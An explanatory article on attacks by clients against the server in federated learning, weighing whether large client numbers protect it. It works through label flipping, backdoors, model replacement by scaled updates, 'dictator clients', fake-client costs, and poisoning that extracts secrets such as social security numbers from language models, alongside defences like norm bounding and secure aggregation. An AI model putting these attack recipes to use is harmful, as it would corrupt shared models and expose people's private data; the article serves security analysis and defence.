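# Attacks by clients on the server in federated learning, and whether many clients protect it

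## How federated learning works and why many clients are expected to protect it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A central server sends copies of the model to the owners' devices or computers, called clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data and returns only the changes, which the server combines into a new version of the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, which hold messages and photographs that would be useful for training but that their owners may not want to upload. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists later uses, including Google's keyboard, Apple's speech recognition for Siri and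 credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank.

Federated learning keeps the data away from the server, but part of the training runs on machines that the server's operator does not own. Whoever controls a client can try to send something other than an honest result. People often worry little about this because there are so many clients, but whether that protects the server depends on what happens to each client's contribution.

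### One round on a phone keyboard

Google's keyboard app, Gboard, suggests the next word while its user types. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google trained the models behind this and related features. The models were small neural networks with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and Google trained each one on phones of one language and region. Xu and colleagues could only estimate the number of phones in each such population, N, because phones come and go. Their estimates ranged from 0.8 million to 16.6 million.

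Training proceeds in rounds. A round begins when phones report to the server that they are free, which they do only while idle, charging and connected to an unmetered network such as wi-fi. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019), which describes Google's production system, explains that these conditions are set so that training does not slow the phone, drain its battery or use up its data allowance. The server selects n of the phones that have reported. McMahan and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding clients beyond a certain point, so there is little reason to select more than needed. Xu and colleagues set n to at least 6,500. The server then sends every selected phone the current model and a program for training it.

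The phone trains the model on its stored text, one small batch at a time. For each batch, it compares the model's predictions with the words the user typed and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. Nobody has to label the data, because the next word typed is the right answer. When the phone has finished, it subtracts the model it received from the model it now has. The difference is its update, a list of several million numbers, one for each parameter.

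The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model, and starts the next round by sending the new model to a new selection of phones. It ignores phones that report too late and abandons the round if too few report in time. After several thousand rounds, Google's engineers test the model and release it to users.

### The averaging formula

Write θₜ for the model's parameters at the start of round t, and Δₖ for the update from client k. The server computes

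θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η (w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ)

Here η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in one round; at η = 1 it moves by exactly the average. The number wₖ is the weight of client k, and the n weights add up to 1. In Federated Averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, a client's weight is proportional to its number of training examples. If all clients count equally, as in the Gboard models, every weight is 1/n and the bracket is the ordinary mean. Plain averaging means combining updates in either way without limiting the size of any one update.

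McMahan and colleagues wrote their rule as an average of the clients' complete models. This is equivalent when η = 1, because every client started from θₜ and the weights add up to 1, so the average of the models is θₜ plus the average of the differences.

Every client in a round has to start from the same model, because averaging neural networks does not necessarily give a useful network. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a separate set of 600 images. Their average performed badly when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower error on the whole training set than either network.

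Real clients' data differ far more than two random samples of digits do. Some people write in slang and others in legal language, and some send hundreds of messages a day while others send a few a week. McMahan and colleagues treated this heterogeneity as a defining property of the federated setting. It makes honest updates differ in direction and length, so an unusual update doesn't prove that a client is malicious. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by researchers from some two dozen institutions, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) point out that a rule that discards updates far from the median may discard those of people whose data are just uncommon.

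### Devices and organisations

The keyboard is a case of cross-device training, in which the clients are consumer devices. Avent and colleagues give a typical population of a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Xu and colleagues' 6,500 phones are a little above the typical range for a round. The server does not address devices by name, and its design assumes that nearly every round includes devices that have not taken part before. The design must also allow for 5% or more of the devices in a round dropping out before they finish.

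In cross-silo training, the clients are organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that want a joint model but cannot pool their records. Avent and colleagues give a range of 2 to 100 clients, and Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, say there are usually fewer than a hundred. Each organisation has a known identity, is almost always available and can take part in every round.

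Avent and colleagues observe that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant in the cross-device setting but have an enormous effect in the cross-silo one. If ten hospitals are weighted equally, for example, each contributes a tenth of every average. Shejwalkar and colleagues do consider hostile updates an unlikely danger in cross-silo training, but because the participants are bound by contracts and have professionally maintained software, not because there are many of them. The argument that having many clients protects the server applies to phones and similar devices.

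### What the server cannot see

The training data never leave the client, so the operator cannot check them for tampering or count them. FedAvg weights each client by the number of examples it claims to have. Many defences against corrupted data start by examining the data or a clean sample that resembles them, and Avent and colleagues note that these defences do not carry over directly to federated learning.

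The server receives the updates and could in principle inspect them one by one, but this would threaten clients' privacy. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, explain why with a keyboard model. Such a model commonly has parameters that belong to a single word and change only if that word occurs in the phone's text. Anyone who reads the update can therefore list the recently typed words by looking for nonzero entries. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, carried out attacks of this general kind on Gboard's next-word model. The attacks recovered typed words with high accuracy and could also reconstruct their order, and adding noise on the phone did not stop them.

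Google first protects updates through policy and access control. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023), Google's service averages updates immediately, does not log them individually and gives nobody access to them. Instead of relying on that promise, secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server learn the sum of the updates while each update stays hidden.

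For example, three phones might hold the numbers 12, 30 and 5, with all arithmetic wrapping around at 100, so that 140 becomes 40. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its own number and the other subtracts. The first and second phones agree on 47, the first and third on 81, and the second and third on 26. The first phone sends 12 + 47 + 81, which wraps to 40. The second sends 30 − 47 + 26, which is 9, and the third sends 5 − 81 − 26, which wraps to 98. Each of these numbers looks random to the server. Their sum is 147, which wraps to 47. This equals 12 + 30 + 5, because each secret was added once and subtracted once. In the real protocol, the secrets are as long as the updates.

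If a phone drops out halfway, it leaves behind secrets that no longer cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each phone split its secrets into pieces and distribute them among the other phones, so that those that remain can together help the server remove the uncancelled secrets. Their 2016 protocol tolerates losing up to a third of the participants.

Secure aggregation protects the clients from the server. Every threat that Bonawitz and colleagues analysed in that paper assumes that the users follow the protocol honestly and the server tries to learn too much. Secure aggregation makes it harder to protect the server from the clients, because it hides hostile updates as well as honest ones, and Avent and colleagues describe it as an obstacle to most defences. Google used it for two of the more than twenty keyboard models that Xu and colleagues reported.

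### The resilience assumption

When the operator can inspect neither the data nor the updates, much of the case for the server's safety depends on the number of clients. In *Remote Rowhammer Attack using Adversarial Observations on Federated Learning Clients*, first posted in May 2025, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2025) say that researchers have studied attacks by clients on the server less because they assume that "a large collective of clients offer resilience". This description is fair for attacks on the server as a machine, which Yuan and colleagues had in mind, but it fits attacks on the model less well, because there is a large literature on those attacks in which some researchers argue that having many clients does not provide this resilience. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite earlier claims that plain averaging fails with even one hostile client, but dispute them.

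Let m be the number of hostile clients in a population of N clients, and let M = m/N be the attackers' share.

If an attacker controls one phone in a round of 6,500, that phone's update has a weight of 1/6,500 in the average, or about 0.015%. If the update points the wrong way but is of ordinary size, the other 6,499 updates outweigh it.

The owner of a single phone also cannot count on taking part in a given round. For the Spanish-language model in Spain, Xu and colleagues estimated a population of about 4.21 million phones, enough to fill some 647 rounds without using any phone twice. A timer on each phone limited how soon it could take part again, and in practice at least 313 rounds passed between two appearances of the same phone. At that spacing, a phone could take part at most ten times in 3,000 rounds. The timer was meant to protect privacy, and it ran on the phone, so it restrains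 only phones that run Google's software unaltered. To take part in every round, an attacker needs many phones. If the server selects clients uniformly at random, a round contains nM hostile clients on average.

Controlling many phones is expensive. Published attacks often assume that the attacker holds up to 25% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues calculate that for Gboard, with roughly one billion installations, this would mean compromising 250 million devices. Their calculation counts every installation, but the relevant N is the population of the model under attack, which can be a thousand times smaller than the number of people who have the app. The smallest keyboard population in Xu and colleagues' list has 0.8 million phones. A quarter of that is 200,000, which is still a great many phones to take over.

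Taken together these points make a respectable argument. It runs together three claims, however, and each of them can fail while the others hold.

1. **The attacker share is small.** This is a claim about who controls the clients. A large N supports it only if m does not grow along with N. When both grow tenfold, M stays the same, and so does the average number of attackers in a round.

2. **Each client's influence is bounded.** Plain averaging fixes a client's weight but not the length of its update, and the client's pull on the model is the product of the two. A real bound needs a further rule. Norm bounding is the simplest: the system scales down any update whose length exceeds a limit τ, so that with equal weights no client contributes more than τ/n to the average. Xu and colleagues used such a limit, for the sake of privacy, and had the phones themselves apply it.

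3. **The harm comes only through the average.** Outweighing a hostile client helps only if the client's sole means of doing damage is the number it adds to a sum. But the server also receives messages, runs a cryptographic protocol with its clients and writes what they send into its memory. A client that makes the protocol fail, or that disturbs the memory as Yuan and colleagues set out to do, has no need to outvote the honest clients.

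## What hostile clients can do to the server, and how this differs from attacks on privacy

A hostile client can make the server's model worse, plant a hidden fault in it, or prevent training altogether. Shejwalkar and colleagues classify attackers who poison the model by their aim, knowledge and capabilities. Their taxonomy leaves out attackers who stop training, although having many honest clients protects the server least against them.

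### Worse models and stopped services

Untargeted poisoning aims to lower the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs in general. One simple method is label flipping. If the clients are training a model to read handwritten digits, each hostile client relabels its images of the digit y as 9 − y, so zeros are labelled 9, ones are labelled 8, and so on. It then trains on these data in the normal way, and its update shifts the model towards wrong answers. Shejwalkar and colleagues regard untargeted poisoning as a serious concern for deployed systems, partly because it can go unnoticed for a long time. An operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it would have reached 85% without the attack, and a competitor could profit from the difference.

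A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only on inputs the attacker has chosen and leaves its ordinary accuracy largely unchanged. For example, a model might recognise cars correctly except when there are stripes in the background. Other backdoors need a trigger that someone adds to the input, such as a small letter F in an image. Only the attacker knows the trigger, so testing the model on ordinary images does not reveal the backdoor.

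A client can disrupt the service by sending a wrong value in the masked sum from the previous section. In that example, the three phones sent 40, 9 and 98, and the total wrapped around to 47, the correct answer. If the first phone sends 73 instead of 40, the total is 180, which wraps to 80. Every message looks random, so the server cannot tell which phone spoiled the sum. An operator who notices the error can discard the round to keep it out of the model, but then the model learns nothing from that round. An attacker who can do this in every round stops the training.

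The literature uses "availability" for both degraded models and disrupted service. Shejwalkar and colleagues class untargeted poisoning as an availability violation because wrong answers to unmodified inputs "cause service disruption for benign users". An engineer would use the same term for a crashed server. *Federated Learning Attacks and Defenses* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2022) classes poisoning under integrity instead. With untargeted poisoning, the rounds finish on time but the operator releases a model that is worse than it should be. Service disruption instead makes rounds fail or takes the server down, so there may be no new model to release.

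Many papers also describe Byzantine attacks, a term from distributed computing for participants that behave arbitrarily, whether through malice or a software fault. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for attempts to keep the model from converging on good parameters. If such an attack succeeds, the operator has no usable model even though every training round finished. This is best understood as an extreme form of untargeted poisoning, because the attack still does its damage through the average of the clients' updates.

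### What the attacker knows and controls

Attackers also differ in how much of the client they control. A data poisoner can change only the training data, and the app's unaltered software computes the update from them. A model poisoner has broken into the device and writes the update directly. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient, the rate at which the result changes when x or y changes, is always 0 or 1, so no false data can make it 50, but a model poisoner can write 50 into the update.

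An attacker's knowledge of the model is either "whitebox" or "nobox". A whitebox attacker sees the current parameters whenever the server selects one of its clients. A nobox attacker never sees the parameters or outputs of the model in training. Using the app doesn't reveal them, because the model that makes suggestions on a phone is separate from the one in training. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that attackers know only the data on the clients they control, and that these clients can share data and updates with one another. They consider it possible in principle, but impractical, for attackers to know the honest clients' data as well.

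Finally, attacks differ in timing. An offline attacker poisons its clients once, before training starts, while an online attacker keeps adjusting the poisoning during training.

Two kinds of access, two levels of knowledge and two kinds of timing give eight possible attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues rule out six of them:

- A model poisoner who cannot see the model, whether online or offline, does not exist. Anyone who controls the training software on a device sees the model that arrives there.
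- Seeing the model regularly takes control of so many devices that most rounds include at least one of them. An attacker who has broken into that many would write the updates directly and adapt them as training proceeds. It would not settle for poisoning data, online or offline, or for poisoning updates only once. This removes three combinations.
- A data poisoner who cannot see the model has nothing to adapt to, so online data poisoning without sight of the model makes little sense.

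Of the two remaining attackers, one falsifies the data on its clients once, without seeing the model. The other has broken into its clients, sees the model and rewrites their updates throughout training. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that the first could control up to about 0.1% of the clients in a real cross-device system, and the second, whose task is harder, up to about 0.01%.

The first of the three arguments applies in any setting, but the second depends on the cross-device setting. In cross-silo training, every client receives the model in every round, so a dishonest hospital or bank sees it without breaking into anything. The estimates of the attackers' share also depend on the operator being able to keep out fake clients. If one computer can pose as thousands of phones, the difficulty of breaking into real phones no longer limits attackers.

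### Attacks on privacy

Someone attacking privacy wants to learn what is in somebody else's data. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines membership inference as determining whether a specific example was part of the training set. This can be harmful even if the attacker already has the example. Chen and colleagues mention models that classify diseases. If a hospital trained such a model only on patients with a certain illness, knowing that a patient's record was in the training set reveals the diagnosis. Data reconstruction goes further and recovers the training data themselves, such as a photograph or the text of a message.

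In attacks on privacy, the attacker is often the server, because it receives the updates. *TIGER* (2026), a paper on recovering text from updates, distinguishes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol and studies the updates it receives, from a malicious server, which alters the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more. A malicious server can extract much more, but it is more likely to be detected because clients may be able to examine the model.

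*Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which a malicious server alters the training program but leaves the model looking normal. A few added lines of code make the client train a second, hidden model alongside the real one, using some of the same parameters. The hidden model memorises the client's images, each under its own numerical code. When the client returns its update, the server uses the codes to retrieve the images. In tests, the attack recovered nearly 512 images at a time from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, and nearly 64 from two collections of larger photographs. The attack works only if the client runs the altered program. Gong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could slip the code into a shared software library, since developers often install these without checking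 them closely.

A client cannot see the other clients' updates, but it receives the shared model in every round. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what a client can learn from that model in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*. Four clients trained Llama language models for 60 rounds, in the main experiment on emails from the company Enron. In one test, the attacker gave the shared model the first 80% of an email to complete. With a model of 8 billion parameters, the completion was almost identical to the original for 0.4% of the emails in the first ten rounds and 1.5% in the last ten. Each client used each of its emails only once, so repeated training on the same text does not explain the result.

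Guo and colleagues then improved the attack by comparing the shared model with the previous round's version. If a word has just become more likely in some context, another client's data probably caused this, so the attacker gives that word extra weight. For the same model, this increased leakage by 21.4% when the attacker already had part of the text. Few attackers would already have four fifths of an email, and with four clients, each person's data make up a large part of the total. Still, the attacker in this experiment never has to send a hostile update, so the server has nothing to detect.

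### Who is harmed, and what can be repaired

| | Untargeted poisoning | Backdoor | Service disruption | Attack on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual attacker | Clients | Clients | Clients | The server, sometimes a client |
| Who suffers | The operator and everyone who uses the model | Whoever depends on the model's answer to the chosen inputs | The operator, and users waiting for a better model | The people whose data the clients hold |
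| What researchers measure | Accuracy lost on ordinary inputs | How often the chosen inputs give the attacker's result | Failed rounds, wrong sums, stopped machines | Records recovered, their likeness to the originals, correct guesses about membership |
| Remedy | Retrain, or restore an earlier model | The same, if anyone finds the backdoor | Repeat the round or restart the server | None for data the attacker already has |
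| Effect of client numbers | Depends on the hostile share and on each client's influence | Depends on the hostile share and on each client's influence | One message may be enough | A larger sum hides each client better |

Some damage to the model is temporary. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues consider a client that replaces the whole model with one of its own choosing in a single round, and conclude that the distortion lasts only a few rounds, perhaps one, because honest updates train it away. This recovery doesn't help much if the attacker returns in every round, or if the operator releases the model right after the attack. A loss of privacy can't be reversed in this way, because someone who has read a leaked email still knows what it said even after the operator withdraws the model.

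### How the number of clients enters

Adding clients helps privacy most clearly when the server follows the protocol and sees only the sum of the updates. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, calculated an upper limit on what that sum reveals about one client's update. They measured this as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the sum reduces uncertainty about the update. For one round with n clients, under one set of conditions, the limit is

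I ≤ C d\* / ((n − 1)B) + (d\*/2) log(n/(n − 1))

Here B is the number of examples each client uses in a training step, C is a constant that depends on how the updates are distributed, and d\* is the number of independent directions in which the updates vary. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, so with ten times as many clients, about a tenth as much information leaks. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, Elkordy and colleagues estimated the leakage at less than 5% of the information in a batch of training data.

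Under the formula, the limit on leakage falls as n grows, but it can still be high. If d\* is a million and n is 6,500, the second term alone allows about 111 bits per round, enough for about fourteen characters of text. Leakage also grows with the number of rounds. The proof assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which is not true of phone users.

Privacy also depends on how many clients contribute to each parameter. In a keyboard model, for example, if only one of 6,500 users has typed a rare surname, the sum for the parameters specific to that surname is just that user's update, so summing doesn't hide it. A malicious server can cause this on purpose. The protocol in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) therefore reveals the sum for a parameter only if at least a set number of honest clients have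 contributed to it.

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed how a malicious server can isolate one client's update, regardless of how many clients take part. The server sends the normal model to its victim and an altered one to everybody else. The altered model makes the other clients' updates zero, so the sum of all the updates equals the victim's update. Clients could discover the attack by comparing the models they received.

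When a client attacks other clients' privacy, the presence of many clients can hide whose data leaked but does not prevent the leak. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a system in which pharmaceutical companies train a joint model through secure aggregation. A malicious company could still learn that one of the others had used a certain training example, but it could not tell which one as long as all of them took part in every round.

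Poisoning depends on the share of clients that are hostile, M, and on each client's influence. A larger round increases neither, but it can make disrupting the service easier. If the server selects n clients at random, the chance that at least one is hostile is 1 − (1 − M)ⁿ. At M = 0.01%, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider the practical limit for model poisoners, a round of 50 clients includes an attacker about 0.5% of the time, and a round of 6,500 about 48% of the time. If one malformed message is enough to spoil a round, the attacker can do so despite having a tiny weight in the average.

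### Poisoning the model to steal data

An attacker may also poison the model to steal data. *Cronus* (2019), a paper on a more robust form of collaborative training, describes an active version of membership inference that works this way. The attacker has a record and wants to know whether another client trained on it, so it sends an update that makes the shared model worse at predicting that record. It then watches whether the prediction improves again, as it does when an honest client holds the record and trains on it. If no other client holds the record, the prediction tends to stay bad.

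*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar opposition to extract secrets that the attacker has never seen. Suppose an honest client's records include a form containing a social security number. The hostile client knows the layout of the form but not the number. It fills in copies of the form with random numbers and trains its model to give them all a low probability, while the honest client's training makes the true number more likely. The shared model can fit both only by memorising the true number, which the attacker then extracts by prompting the model to complete the form. With a single hostile client, Al Mamun and colleagues recovered up to 100% of the target secrets from language models. The server's averaging scales the hostile update by that client's weight, so this attack, like ordinary poisoning, depends on the attacker's influence.

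*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies one hostile client among ten that tries to reconstruct the others' images. The client subtracts one round's model from the next to get that round's combined update, then searches for images that would have produced it. This works better while the model is poorly trained, so the client also sends updates that point the wrong way to slow training. Secure aggregation does not protect against this attacker, because it works from the shared model that every participant receives. Yue and colleagues expect reconstruction to become less accurate as the number of clients grows, since the combined update then mixes more people's data.

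### Hiding updates also hides poisoners

Secure aggregation hides poisoned updates along with honest ones. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues point out that defences against poisoning usually need the individual updates. The server may test how each update affects the model's accuracy, or compare its size and direction with the rest, and it can do neither if it has only the sum. Even norm bounding has this problem. The phones that trained Google's keyboard models applied the limit τ themselves, and under ordinary secure aggregation the server cannot check that they did. A model poisoner, who controls the software on the device, can skip that step. Some newer protocols make each client prove that its hidden update obeys a limit, though this takes extra computation.

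Differential privacy avoids the conflict in principle. In the version that Blanco-Justicia and colleagues discuss, each client adds random noise to its update so that no single record noticeably changes what it sends, and the server can still inspect the noisy updates one by one. But they conclude that adding enough noise to protect people properly makes the model too inaccurate to be useful.

They propose instead that clients pass their updates to one another before submitting them, so that the server can examine every update without knowing which client produced it. They recommend this only when the data contain nothing that identifies a person. Typed messages often contain names, so they do not meet that condition.

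Defending the model can also weaken privacy directly. A rule that discards suspicious updates leaves fewer clients in the sum, which Yue and colleagues argue makes the remaining clients' data easier to reconstruct. In their experiments, a badly chosen defence improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10 to 15% compared with no defence.

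## What calculation shows about averaging over many clients

A client in a large round has a tiny weight, but under plain averaging it can make up for this by sending an update with a large norm.

### Replacing the model in one round

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, worked out how long the update has to be. In their attack, called model replacement, the attacker trains a model X of its own, for instance one with a backdoor, and tries to make the server adopt it. If all n clients in the round have equal weights, the attacker sends

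Δ₁ = (n/η)(X − θₜ)

The server multiplies every update by η/n, which cancels the attacker's factor of n/η. The next model is therefore

θₜ₊₁ = X + (η/n)(Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

The server's new model is the attacker's model plus the honest clients' contribution from that round. Late in training, honest updates largely cancel out, so the result is very close to the attacker's model. Earlier in training, the honest contribution is larger, so the replacement is less exact.

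Suppose one of the model's parameters is 2, the attacker wants it to be 5, and η is 1. There are 1,000 clients in the round, and the honest ones would raise the parameter by 0.01 on average. The attacker sends 3,000, and the parameter moves to about 5.01. With 10,000 clients, the attacker gets the same result by sending 30,000, so a larger round only requires a larger multiplier.

The formula does not include the population size, N. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a multiplier of 100 both in a test with 100 participants and in one with more than 80,000. They report that the attack's performance does not depend on the number of clients in a round, whereas ordinary data poisoning becomes much weaker as that number grows. A data poisoner's update has a fairly normal length, so honest clients outweigh it.

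*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) shows that if weights differ, the attacker needs a multiplier of 1/(ηw), where w is its own weight. Under FedAvg, a client can raise its weight by overstating its number of examples. If each of 1,000 clients has 100 examples and one claims 10,000, its weight rises from 0.1% to about 9%, and with η = 1 the multiplier it needs falls from 1,000 to about 11.

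The attacker does not need to know n or η in advance. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest raising the multiplier each round and watching the result. Half the necessary multiplier still moves the model about halfway to X. An attacker who also knew the other clients' updates could subtract them and reach X exactly. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues state in a lemma that one client can force any weighted sum to any value, provided its own weight is not zero. They add that an attacker can use the previous round to estimate the other clients' updates, because updates change little once the model is close to its final state.

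A server that inspects individual updates can easily notice one a thousand times the usual length. Secure aggregation prevents that inspection, and its arithmetic doesn't exclude such an update. Its sums wrap around at a fixed number, which must be large enough for the total of n honest values and therefore leaves room for a single value n times as large. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object that more than half of the industrial platforms they surveyed do not use secure aggregation. The operators of those platforms could catch the attack, but they would have to add a check, because plain averaging doesn't include one.

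### Dictator clients

*Power to the Clients* (Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025) describes "dictator clients", which try to make the final model look as if they alone had trained it. In the paper's setting, every client takes part in every round and sends its gradient, the direction in which its error increases. The server adds up the gradients, multiplies the sum by η and subtracts the result from the model.

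The dictator compares the server's model before and after a round to find the sum of all the gradients, then subtracts its own to get the others' total. If the others' gradients for some parameter added up to 8, the dictator includes −8 in its next update to cancel them. It repeats this every round, always one round late, so only the honest clients' most recent contribution remains in the model.

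Alongside this, the dictator keeps a private model that it trains only on its own data. Write θ̂ₜ₊₁ for the private model after its next step. The dictator's update, which Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri write as a combination of several gradients and models, simplifies to

(θₜ − θ̂ₜ₊₁)/η

This is model replacement with the private model as X. The sign is reversed because this server subtracts gradients, and the factor n is missing because it subtracts their sum rather than their average. Extra honest clients give the dictator more to cancel, so it has to send a larger update, but they do not prevent the attack.

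Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri tested this with five clients, each holding images of two of the ten handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave a model with 66% to 96% accuracy, depending on which client's digits it was tested on. With one dictator, accuracy was at least 94% on the dictator's digits and 0% on everyone else's. The 0% is less surprising given that a model trained only on images of 0 and 1 never outputs 7. The attack also worked when one randomly chosen client dropped out of each round. When all five clients acted as dictators, they cancelled one another's contributions and the model's error grew rapidly.

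These are cross-silo conditions, and Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri leave partial participation to future work. The simplified formula gives some idea of what would happen on phones. A dictator needs only its private model and the server's current one, so it could miss any number of rounds and still replace the model when the server next selected it. But while it was absent, honest clients would train the model back towards their own data.

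### What a limit on length changes

Norm bounding limits the norm of each client's update to τ, so with n equally weighted clients, no client can move the average by more than τ/n, however much it multiplies its update. In a test by Sun and colleagues with 30 clients per round, a limit of 3 meant that a single attacker could move the model by at most 0.1 in each round.

If a round contains h hostile clients, they do most damage when their updates all point the same way, and together they then move the average by at most hτ/n. Under uniform random selection, h is nM on average, so the expected hostile pull per round is at most

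nM × τ/n = Mτ

The number of clients in the round cancels out. A larger round contains more attackers, but each of them counts for proportionally less. (The server's learning rate scales honest and hostile updates alike, so η is set to 1 here.)

Population size matters only through M = m/N. Operators do not usually select more clients per round as the population grows. Sun and colleagues describe a realistic system as having ten million users or more, with perhaps 100 to 1,000 selected per round. The table starts from a population of one million with 100 attackers and shows the effect of changing each number. The last column gives the largest expected pull, added up over 3,000 rounds.

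| | N | m | n | Chance of an attacker in a round | Hostile updates in 3,000 rounds | Total hostile pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.5% | 300 | 0.3τ |
| N doubles | 2,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 4.9% | 150 | 0.15τ |
| N and m double | 2,000,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 9.5% | 300 | 0.3τ |
| n doubles | 1,000,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 18% | 600 | 0.3τ |

Doubling the number of clients halves the attackers' combined pull on the model if the number of attackers stays at 100, and leaves it unchanged if the number of attackers also doubles. The pull is small in both cases. At 0.3τ, all the hostile updates during training push the model less than a third as far as one full-length update would if the server applied it without averaging.

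Without the limit, each selected attacker can replace the model, so a larger population only delays the attack. With 100 attackers in a population of one million, the server takes about 10 rounds on average to select the first one. In a population of two million, it takes about 20. The population would have to be about 430 million for the server to have an even chance of completing 3,000 rounds without selecting an attacker.

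*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), a paper on backdoor attacks, accordingly treats norm bounding as necessary against model replacement. *RoFL* (2021), which combines norm bounding with secure aggregation, suggests that the limit can leave a model poisoner with little advantage over someone who follows the protocol but trains on poisoned data. The attacker's remaining influence depends on the share of selected clients it controls. Consistent with this, norm bounding stopped a single dictator among five clients in Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri's tests, but two cooperating dictators, with 40% of the clients, still got 65% and 51% accuracy on their own digits, while the other three clients got between 0% and 11%.

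### Why a small pull can still do harm

Mτ limits how far the attackers can shift the average, but even a small shift can matter when the honest updates average to something small. If that honest average has length a, attackers who push in the opposite direction can halt the model's progress when Mτ exceeds (1 − M)a. Honest clients have different data, so their updates partly cancel and a is usually well below τ. It shrinks further as training nears its end. If M is 0.01%, the attackers prevail only once a has fallen to about 0.01% of τ, whereas if M is 5%, a only has to fall to about 5% of τ, which is much easier to reach.

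A backdoor may need even less, because honest clients whose data lack the chosen inputs have little reason to correct the model's answers to them. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports that a single client among 20 defeated norm bounding in tests on small photographs. The client adapted its update to the limit, and none of the limits that left the model usable stopped it. However, one client in 20 is 5%, which is 500 times the share in the table's first row.

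The limit also requires the weights to be equal, or at least capped. A client with weight w can move the average by up to wτ, so the client that falsely claimed 10,000 examples would have 91 times its proper influence without exceeding τ.

### When M is larger than it looks

The formula Mτ assumes that hostile and honest clients are equally likely to take part. Honest phones wait until they are idle and charging, but an attacker can make its phones report whenever it likes. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give the hostile share among active clients as

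m·p_B / (m·p_B + (N − m)·p_H)

where p_B and p_H are the probabilities that a hostile and an honest client take part. If hostile phones take part ten times as often as honest ones, a share of 0.01% in the population becomes about 0.1% among active clients. The total pull in the table's first row rises from 0.3τ to about 3τ.

An attacker who can register fake clients increases N and m together. To reach a share M alongside H honest clients, the attacker needs MH/(1 − M) fake ones. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices a fake client at one dollar and considers a system with 3,400 honest clients. A 10% share of that system takes 378 fake clients and costs $378, and a 30% share takes 1,458 and costs $1,458. The operator would see the number of clients grow while the model became less safe. The attacker's cost does rise in proportion to the number of honest clients. At the same price, a 10% share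 alongside a million honest clients would cost about $111,000.

### How often the server selects an attacker

The chance that a round of n clients contains at least one hostile client is 1 − (1 − M)ⁿ, where M is the fraction of clients that are hostile. With M at 0.01%, this chance rises from 0.5% for 50 clients to 39% for 5,000. If updates have no length limit, one hostile client is enough for an attack, so larger rounds help the attacker.

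This formula treats every draw as independent, which is accurate when the population is much larger than the round. In a small population, each honest client the server selects raises the share of attackers among the rest, so the exact chance is higher than the formula gives. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) works out a case with 100 clients, 5 of them hostile and 20 selected per round. The exact chance is 68%, while the formula gives 64%.

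More clients per round help the defender if the server uses a robust aggregation rule such as the median, which works only while hostile clients are a minority of the round. The hostile share varies more from round to round when rounds are small. If 10% of the population is hostile and each round has 10 clients, attackers have a 0.16% chance of making up at least half of any one round, but about a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 3,000 rounds. With 50 clients per round, the chance for a single round is about one in a trillion.

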